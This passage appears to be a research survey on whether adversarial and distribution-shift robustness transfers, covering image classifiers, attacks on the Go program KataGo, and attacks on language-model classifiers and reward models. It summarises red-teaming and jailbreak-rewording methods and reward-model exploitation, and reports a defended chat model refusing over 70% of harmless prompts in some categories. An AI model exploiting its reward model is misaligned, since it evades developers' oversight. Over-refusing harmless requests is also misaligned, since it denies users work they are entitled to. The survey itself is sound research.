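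Kang and colleagues also tested training methods that use no adversarial examples. One was AugMix, which mixes random image changes and had kept more than half of its gain on Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions. It raised a standard network's score on the unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering ordinary accuracy. Pretraining another network on about a billion images raised its score less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

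### A case where robustness to one excludes robustness to the other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a simple classification problem in which no training method can remove such trade-offs.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Each of these d features gives almost no information about the label by itself, but together they can give a lot.

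For example, if d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η is 0.03. The sum of the 10,000 weak features averages 300 for a positive example, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An l-infinity attacker who can move every feature by 2η = 0.06 can lower that average to −300, which makes the sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can lower x₀ only from 1 to 0.94. An attacker with an l-1 limit of 2 can change x₀ from +1 to −1, but can change the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses x₀ therefore resists the l-infinity attack, and one that uses the sum resists the l-1 attack.

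According to the theorem, if the l-infinity limit is 2η and the l-1 limit is 2, every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half. A classifier that always answers +1 gets an average of one half.

After the l-infinity attack, a positive example's x₀ still looks positive (to the extent that x₀ is reliable), but its weak features look exactly like those of a negative example. After an l-1 attack that flips x₀, a negative example also has an x₀ that looks positive and weak features that look negative. The two attacked examples follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. No classifier can tell them apart, even with more data or a larger network.

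Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts of an image. Their bound approaches one half as the number of positions the attacker can choose from grows.

The proof assumes that the features split cleanly into one strong signal and many faint, independent ones, and that the perturbation limits are large enough to reverse each group completely. Tramèr and Boneh show that, with other settings of the same toy problem, a classifier can be robust to both l-infinity and l-1 perturbations. They also say that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so they need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The theorem shows that the data alone can cause a trade-off, but not how large the trade-off is for photographs or whether there has to be one.

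Their experiments on CIFAR-10 found a milder conflict. A normally trained network had 0% accuracy under both l-infinity and l-1 attacks. Training on l-1 attacks transferred substantially, raising accuracy to about 66% on those attacks and 53% on l-infinity attacks. Training on l-infinity attacks raised it to 71% on those but only about 19% on l-1 attacks. A network trained on the more damaging attack for each picture reached 61.1% against an attacker free to choose either. Without a trade-off, it could have reached 66.2%.

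Robustness to two attacks separately did not always carry over to a mixture of them. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on l-infinity changes and on rotations and shifts, scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one of the two and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

On handwritten digits, they also found that robustness can appear to transfer when it hasn't. A network trained on l-infinity attacks seemed to resist l-1 and l-2 attacks too, but only when those attacks used gradients. The network had learned to ignore small pixel values, so a small step changed nothing and the gradient gave the attacker no direction. Attacks that don't need gradients broke it. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) found a related gap between tests and proofs. On some datasets, networks with proven l-infinity robustness resisted the l-2 attacks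 on many pictures, but the proofs could not rule out l-2 error rates above 99%.

These are small networks from 2019, but the problem persists in more recent image models. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews later work and calls the gains from new training objectives marginal. It considers larger models and combinations of models too resource-intensive for practical use.

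### New opponents for Go programs

Earlier research found an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although the same opponent loses to human amateurs. This happened even though Go should be an easier setting for defense, because the best programs play far better than any human, the rules limit an attacker to legal moves, and a program that trains by playing against itself is already training against an opponent. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. People can learn this *cyclic attack* and can easily learn to defend against it.

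Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They froze each defended program and trained new opponents to beat it. The opponents could query the program but could not see its internal parameters. KataGo explores possible continuations before it moves, and the researchers measure this search in *visits*. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits a move.

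KataGo's developer had built the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) started from hand-made positions containing the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. The attacker was then trained further, using only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Another opponent found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more. The developer then added positions from these new attacks to the practice games, but Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

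For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the current attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest against itself. Given enough search, each version beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds. The final version still lost 90% of games to a newly trained attacker that had used 26% as much computing power, although it lost only 42% at 65,536 visits. A separate opponent, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

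For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Convolutional networks process the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings. Transformers don't have that restriction. A retrained cyclic attacker still beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

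Most of the attacks that worked reliably were versions of the cyclic attack. They differed in the size and shape of the ring and in the stones inside it, changes that a human player can handle easily. The defences therefore failed to transfer even between variants of one attack. They did make successful attacks require more computing power. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took much more, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

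### Attacks on language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how model size affects robustness. They turned language models into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam or which of two answers is less harmful. The attacks add a short string of text to the input. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack but gets wrong after it.

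Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times larger.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. Each round added 200 freshly attacked examples to a pool, and the model trained on a mixture of these and clean examples. On several tasks the success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. They then changed the attack in different ways:

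- *A weaker attack.* Training against a strong attack, which uses the model's gradients to choose the added text, protected models of every size against a weaker method. Size made no difference to how much carried over.
- *A stronger attack.* Training against random text gave limited protection against the strong attack. For small models the success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.
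- *A new position.* The models had trained with the added text at the end. When it came 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

The last result resembles Jia and Liang's, whose reading model learned to ignore a distractor at the end of a paragraph but failed when the distractor moved to the start. Increasing model size helped robustness transfer to a nearby attack position but not to a distant one, at least up to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers ran the test at the beginning of the input only once per model because it took so much compute, so the details of that result are less certain.

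They also compared how much computing power attackers and defenders need. If a defender doubled the computing power for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage against an unfamiliar attack. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

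*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares more kinds of attack, on models that score texts. A *reranker* orders search results by relevance, and a *reward model* rates an AI system's answers so that developers can train the system towards higher ratings. One group of attacks edits an irrelevant or bad text, step by step, until it outscores a good one. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text, and succeeds if the score goes up. The table shows attack success rates (%).

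| Model | Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | No attacks | 94.2 | 97.9 | 21.1 |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 23.0 |
| Reranker | Word swaps | 85.2 | 88.3 | 21.8 |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 96.2 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 0.3 |
| Reward model | No attacks | 93.3 | 95.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 |
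| Reward model | Word swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 0.03 |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 0.03 |

The editing attacks succeed often partly because they can take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidate edits at each. Training on either kind of edit helped with the other. But for rerankers, training on edits did not protect against inserted sentences, and training on inserted sentences did not protect against edits. Reward models showed more transfer. Training one on inserted text raised the average number of simple edits an attack needed from 98 to 163, although most attacks still succeeded. The combined training protected against the widest range of attacks, but it included versions of most of the attacks in the test, so this is weak evidence of transfer.

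*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on just two attacks, one that inserts visible characters and one that uses invisible ones. Against other attacks of the same classes, its success was within 2.3 points of that of a filter trained on all of them. The protection transferred much less well, and less evenly, to attacks that worked by a different mechanism, and the paper calls it "class-bounded".

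*CHASE* (2026) reports broader transfer for chat models. Its attacking model learned by trial and reward to rephrase harmful requests without fixed templates. Training against these varied rewordings protected the defended model against a wider range of attacks than training on fixed templates did. The paper attributes this to the attacker finding basic ways of framing a request that many other attacks also use. Some of the gain may come from caution, because the defended model also refused more than 70% of harmless prompts in certain categories, such as those with figurative language.

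### When an opponent chooses the shift

Most networks withstand a great deal of random noise, which is chosen independently of the network, but a very small change in the right direction is enough to cause an error (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). The same holds for simulated weather. In Kang and colleagues' examples, random snow hardly affected a classifier, but snow with the flakes adjusted to mislead it caused confident errors, even though the adjusted flakes were fainter.

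The value of a partial gain depends on whether an opponent chooses the shift. Suppose a classifier scores 50% on each of ten corruptions, and training raises nine of those scores to 90%. If the ten occur equally often, average accuracy rises from 50% to 86%. If an opponent picks the corruption, accuracy stays at 50%, because the opponent will pick the tenth. Uneven transfer, which most of these experiments found, can therefore help a lot against shifts that nobody chooses but hardly at all against an attacker who knows which shift the classifier handles worst.

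An opponent can also respond to the defence, whereas fog does not change because a developer has trained a network on noise. A held-out set of foggy pictures therefore stays a fair test. Once KataGo had trained on the original Go attack, a fair test needed opponents trained afterwards. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to update a defended model when new kinds of attack appear.

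*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out that an ordinary training process can be the opponent. When a language model trains to get high ratings from a reward model, the process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training language models against their reward models. An AI judge preferred the models trained with a robust reward model in about 43 to 47% of comparisons, preferred those trained with an ordinary one in 39 to 43%, and called the rest ties. The difference was small but statistically significant. The attacks used in adversarial training had covered at least some of the ways to exploit the reward model that arose when the language models were trained.

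## ImageNet classifiers tested on artificial distortions and on new photographs

The noise, blur and attacks described so far are synthetic shifts, but developers usually care more about natural ones, such as pictures from a new camera, a new country or a different part of the web. In 2020 two teams disagreed about whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones.

In late 2019, Taori and colleagues posted an early paper that found little transfer on two natural test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues replied with four new datasets and a new training method, and reported several cases where gains did transfer. Taori and colleagues then tested the new method and included the results in the full version of their paper. The two teams' measurements mostly agree, but the teams disagreed about which natural shifts to test on and how much a result on one shows about the others.

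### Seven natural shifts

The full paper tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of the models, 78 had ordinary training and 86 had some robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. Others had trained on far more data than the usual 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of corruption, adversarial attacks and pictures repainted in artistic styles. There were seven natural shifts:

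- *ImageNetV2* contains new photographs, which another team collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.
- *ObjectNet* contains photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- *Single video frames* come from two collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, and count as two shifts.
- *Worst nearby frames* come from the same two collections and count as two more. A model gets credit only if it is right about the chosen frame and up to 20 similar-looking neighbours.
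- *ImageNet-A* contains photographs from Flickr and other sites. Its makers kept only those that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

People had checked the labels, so an ideal classifier should be about as accurate on these sets as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most models were less accurate, and their accuracy on the ordinary photographs predicted the size of the drop well. Taori and colleagues therefore looked for effective robustness, meaning accuracy on these sets above what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

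### How well synthetic robustness predicted natural robustness

Among the models without ordinary training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of r = 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and r = −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means that corruption robustness accounts for only about 6% of the variation (0.24² ≈ 0.06). An appendix repeats the calculation for all seven shifts, with slightly different figures for ImageNetV2:

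| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single frames, YouTube-BB | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst nearby frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst nearby frames, YouTube-BB | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Synthetic robustness predicted robustness poorly on the three sets of still photographs and better on video. However, the high correlations for adversarial robustness in the video rows need careful interpretation, because the baseline there is accuracy on the single frame. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst nearby frames of ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 points on those of YouTube-BB, which means they lost less accuracy than expected from their single-frame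 results when neighbouring frames also counted.

Adversarial training also generally reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 62% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, against about 76% for a standard ResNet-50. When Taori and colleagues compared ResNet-50s with and without adversarial training, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst ImageNet-Vid frames and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst YouTube-BB frames. Their effective robustness was positive but their relative robustness was negative, so switching to one of them to process video would usually have produced more errors.

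A few augmentations produced networks with both higher accuracy and positive effective robustness on single YouTube-BB frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on these frames by 6.3 points, and training on pictures with Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. YouTube compresses its videos, which may partly explain the first gain. The benefits were not consistent across the other natural shifts.

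Taori and colleagues also found that a correlation between robustness to two shifts is a poor guide to whether training on one improves robustness to the other. Robustness to brightness changes was the best single predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.56) and ObjectNet (0.48), yet training on brightness changes produced no substantial effective robustness on either. An earlier study had found that accuracy on colour changes correlated at about 0.95 with robustness on video, without controlling for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on images with altered saturation and found that it lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for a standard network. On video, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the standard network.

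"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) concluded that gains in robustness to synthetic shifts often carry over to natural ones weakly or not at all. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, though it did not always help.

### How DeepAugment and AugMix alter pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues thought this conclusion too pessimistic about augmentation. Their new method, DeepAugment, does not alter a picture directly, as rotating or blurring does. It passes the picture through a neural network that outputs another picture, and damages that network along the way:

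1. Take a network that turns pictures into pictures. They used two, one designed to compress images and one designed to increase their resolution.
2. Choose random distortions from a hand-written list. These include setting some of the network's weights to zero, reversing their signs, and altering the signals between its layers.
3. Pass each training picture through the damaged network and save the output. The object is still recognisable, but the picture is distorted in a way that depends on its content.
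4. Train the classifier on the clean pictures and the two distorted sets together.

The networks don't need to perform well on their original tasks, since the classifier did about as well in a variant that used small, untrained networks with random weights.

Their best results came from combining DeepAugment with AugMix, which uses simpler operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start by running a picture x through three separate chains, each with one to three random operations. They then average the results with random weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and mix the average with the original:

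x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢ·chainᵢ(x),

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and mixing the original back in limits this.

AugMix also changes the training objective. For each picture, the network produces three sets of predicted probabilities: p for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for two mixed versions. The loss is

L(p, y) + λ·JS(p; p₁; p₂).

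The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ, so the network learns to give the same answer for all three versions. A standard network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 26.9%. Training with one random chain per picture cut it to 17.0%, mixing several chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the Jensen-Shannon term cut it to 11.2%.

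To keep the test fair, the AugMix team left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur. AugMix still lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on undistorted images also fell slightly. But the training images can resemble blurred ones because, as Mintun and colleagues pointed out, slightly shifted copies of a picture look like a blur when overlaid. AugMix helped most on motion blur and contrast.

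### Four new datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues built four test sets that changed different things.

**ImageNet-R** has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The team searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers and then graduate students checked the results. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's error on this set from 63.9% to 53.2%. The network's error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after), so the gain did not come from better ordinary accuracy. The same combination reduced mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 53.6. This is the clearest case in the dispute of a method that improved robustness to both synthetic corruptions and a natural shift.

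**Real Blurry Images** has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, which let the team compare real blur with the four blurs in ImageNet-C. These are error rates (%):

| Change to a ResNet-50 | Artificial blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 58.7 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Pretraining on ten times the labelled data | 59 | 54.8 |
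| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

Every method that helped on artificial blurs also helped on real ones, and adversarial training hurt on both. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as strong support for synthetic benchmarks.

The sizes of the gains give weaker support to the idea that robustness to artificial blurs predicts robustness to real ones. The two augmentations together gained 20 points on the artificial blurs and 7 on the real ones, so about a third of the gain carried over. Pretraining and the larger network gained much less on the artificial blurs, but almost two thirds of that gain carried over. On the artificial blurs, AugMix was clearly better than extra pretraining, but the two were about even on real photographs. The test used only 1,000 real photographs, so each error rate is uncertain by about 1.6 points and the smaller differences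 may be due to chance.

**StreetView StoreFronts** tests how well a network recognises 20 types of business. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system, and each test set changed one of these conditions. An older camera or an earlier year raised the error slightly, from 27.2% to between 27.7% and 28.6%. Only the pictures from France roughly doubled the error, and none of the four augmentations tested brought it below 55%. The best of them, AugMix, reduced the error in France by 1.3 points, but its 0.6-point reduction under the training conditions accounts for part of that gain.

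DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a network can name all the clothes in a picture. Its eight test sets vary the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. Scores are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. A standard ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on ordinary pictures and averaged 55.1 on the shifted ones. None of the interventions raised that average above 58.3. Deleting random rectangles from training pictures resembles hiding part of a garment, but it raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6. Repainting the training pictures in artistic styles, which has no obvious connection to hidden garments, raised it to 43.2.

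### Methods against shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues summarized their results in what they call a highly simplified table of methods against datasets. An entry of "No" means they found either no clear evidence of a benefit or evidence against one.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothing | Shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |
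| Self-attention layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Varied augmentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining on more data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |

Self-attention layers let a network relate distant parts of a picture. The team could keep each set of Street View pictures for only 30 days, so it tested only augmentations on the shopfront images, which left most of that column empty.

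Every method in the table helped on some datasets but not on others. The first two columns agree completely, but their datasets are also the most alike, since ImageNet-C includes blur. The table is therefore evidence against the general assumption that a method that helps on one dataset will help on all of them, although the paper presents it partly as an answer to the sceptics.

Two of the "no" entries depend on how one defines a benefit. Pretraining raised the shifted clothing score from 55.1 to 58.3 and the ordinary score from 77.6 to 80.8, a gain of 3.2 points on each. The network did better on the shifted pictures, which is all the assumption strictly requires, but no better than one would expect from its ordinary score. The "no" for pretraining on ImageNet-R leaves out the large gain from pretraining on Instagram pictures, which Hendrycks and colleagues set aside because those pictures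 may already include many renditions.

### The same networks on both teams' targets

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their tests and confirmed the gain. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, and a larger network had 11.2. On ImageNet-C the ResNet-50 had 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 of a ResNet-50 trained on four of the benchmark's corruptions. The two approaches performed about equally well on single video frames. However, the DeepAugment networks had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

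Robustness to corruptions therefore appeared to carry over to natural shifts when models were tested on ImageNet-R, but not when they were tested on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues' early paper had used only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid. They had written that transfer was *often* small, so the gain on ImageNet-R does not refute them. It does refute the stronger claim that interventions based on synthetic changes cannot help with natural shifts, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues described the view they were answering.

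Texture explains much of the pattern. An embroidered lighthouse has the shape of a lighthouse but the texture of thread, and DeepAugment and AugMix encourage a network to rely less on texture. They don't prepare it for the different architecture of French shopfronts. ImageNetV2 contains the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, so there is no change in texture for these methods to protect against.

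Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built. Models had lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, and the reanalysis estimated that correcting for the bias reduces the loss to 3.6 points. If that is right, much of the gap that augmentation failed to close did not come from any weakness in the models. ObjectNet had labeling problems, but a later check found that a large drop in accuracy remained after correcting for them.

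Even on ImageNet-R, corruption robustness predicted effective robustness well only for some kinds of model. The correlation was 0.35 across all the models that did not use standard training, and it rose to 0.76 when Taori and colleagues left out the adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data. Adversarial training gave conflicting results on ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had an error of 68.6%, against 63.9% for a standard network. But a network that combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its internal signals gained 5.7 points of accuracy and had 22.7 points of effective robustness, the highest for any model trained without extra data.

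### Testing the texture explanation

If reliance on texture were the general cause of failure on shifted pictures, networks that rely more on shape should do better on them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this with 48 ResNet-50s that were trained on ImageNet without outside data and differed only in how they were trained. They showed the networks pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock, and measured how often a network's correct answers named the shape rather than the texture. People choose the shape 96% of the time, while most networks mainly choose the texture.

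Networks that relied more on shape did worse on ordinary photographs, and clear gains on ImageNet-A appeared only among networks that relied strongly on texture. Trends on the other tests often differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest. None of the three biases measured, shape bias and two that concern the frequencies a network uses, could explain performance across all the tests. Some earlier correlations disappeared when the comparison included only networks with the same architecture.

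This weakens the case for texture as a general explanation, but the same network still improved on ImageNet-R after training on altered textures. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that scores on most of their benchmarks were correlated. The exceptions were adversarial attacks and photographs repainted so that texture no longer matches the object. They compared raw accuracies, so part of the correlation may arise because some networks were better trained overall.

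*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports the same split between natural and synthetic shifts in a small comparison of vision transformers. Fine-tuned models led on ImageNet-A in all three runs and, by small margins, on ImageNetV2. This ranking did not hold on ImageNet-C, but that test compares only one fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch, and the paper does not base its main claims on it.

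### More data and larger networks

Extra training data came closest to helping everywhere, but the gains that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 were small. A network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points of effective robustness. One trained partly on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had 1.1, while another trained on the same collection had −0.2. In the best case, extra data narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

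They also tested whether the number of pictures mattered by itself, by training networks on ImageNet subsets with as little as 1/32 of the pictures or with fewer classes. The smaller sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. Adding more pictures of the same kind may therefore not improve effective robustness, at least at this scale, and what the extra pictures contain may matter more.

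Djolonga, Yung and colleagues were more optimistic about scale in their concurrent paper, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They pretrained a large network on 1 million to 13 million labelled images, for different lengths of time, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Moving from the smallest dataset and shortest pretraining to the largest and longest gave a relative reduction in errors of 20 to 30% on most of the shifted sets, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The gains were smallest on YouTube-BB frames. Using the larger network instead of a ResNet-50 cut errors by a further 5 to 20%. But training for too long on too few images could make the large network worse.

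This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that pretraining on about ten times the usual data hardly helped on ImageNet-R. But they used a much smaller network, a ResNet-50. Djolonga and colleagues did not test on renditions, and they reported error reductions rather than effective robustness. Some of their gain therefore reflects better ordinary accuracy, though they note that ImageNet accuracy improved only marginally.

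*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark whose shifts grow gradually in strength, found that larger networks lost less accuracy under the shifts but were also more accurate on ordinary pictures. In one family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and accuracy under shift became negative (−0.36) after controlling for ordinary accuracy, so larger networks in that family were no more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

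Djolonga and colleagues found that some failures arise because objects appear at different sizes in training and in testing. Networks train on random crops of pictures but are tested on a fixed central crop. Testing at a better resolution, sometimes with brief further training at that resolution, often raised accuracy substantially on two natural shifts, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. It rarely helped on the synthetic shift, ImageNet-C, whose pictures come at a fixed size. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the best resolution by looking at the shifted test results, so a developer without such data could not count on the full gain.

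### The best method changes with the shift

In the dispute over ImageNet, each natural test set usually changed several things at once. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, controlled the change more closely. They treat a picture as having a set of attributes, one of which is the label to predict. In a simple dataset of coloured shapes, the label might be the shape and the colour a distraction. They then create three shifts by changing the training data:

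- *Misleading correlation:* most of the hearts are red, so a network can learn to use colour instead of shape.
- *Rare values:* only a handful of the shapes are red.
- *Unseen values:* none of the shapes are red.

Every combination is equally common in the test data. The study covers more than 85,000 models, trained with 19 methods on six datasets. Four datasets show simple objects, and the other two contain real pictures, one of tissue slides from several hospitals and one of animals photographed by wildlife cameras.

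No method was best throughout. The most consistent method for misleading correlations was a learned augmentation, in which a second network redraws each picture with a different value of the distracting attribute. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent for rare values. For unseen values, pretraining did best on the four simple datasets. Of the two real datasets, ordinary augmentation or a method that trains the network to ignore a picture's source did best on the tissue slides, and a different type of network did best on the wildlife pictures.

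Augmentation helped when it imitated the attribute that changed. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on the tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues suggest that an augmentation which does not match a real source of variation can waste the network's capacity. The results also depended on which attribute was the label. Every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour of a shape it had not seen in training, but they did not when the task was to name the shape and the colour was new.

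These results look less favourable to the assumption than those of Jeon and colleagues, who tested the same three kinds of shift and found that a method that helped with one tended to help with the others. The two findings are compatible, because a method can help with all three shifts without being the best for any of them. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining and standard augmentation came close to helping with all three, and they recommend trying both. But they found no way to tell from a dataset alone which method would do best.

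## Whether scores on new test sets agree once ordinary accuracy is accounted for

Suppose four image classifiers score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on ordinary test data. On one shifted test set they score 57%, 58%, 63% and 72%, and on another 47%, 61%, 69% and 71%. Both shifted sets rank the classifiers in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 0.79. This agreement doesn't by itself show that robustness to one shift predicts robustness to the other, because scores on both sets also rise with ordinary accuracy. The agreement may come entirely from some classifiers being better in general. To check, we can remove from each score the part that ordinary accuracy predicts, as effective robustness does, and compare what is left.

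Often very little is left, because for many shifts ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly.

### Thousands of models on one line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. Like Taori and colleagues, they fitted a straight line through the models' accuracies for each pair of ordinary and shifted data, but they used a *probit* scale instead of a logit scale. The probit scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

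| Ordinary data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new pictures collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
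| Rendered household objects | The same objects with new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Models can lose a lot of accuracy under these shifts, but the loss is predictable from their accuracy on the original test set. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, training settings, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the full set) changed its accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the line relating the two. Even nearest-neighbour methods were on that line with modern networks.

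If several shifts each have such a line, scores on them must agree. Miller and colleagues point out that a developer could then choose between models by ordinary accuracy alone. This supports the weakest version of the assumption, and the strict version for any intervention that works by raising ordinary accuracy. It doesn't support the stronger claim, because a model on the line has no extra robustness to transfer. Earlier studies they cite found that robustness interventions brought no improvement over the line on the satellite images, ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

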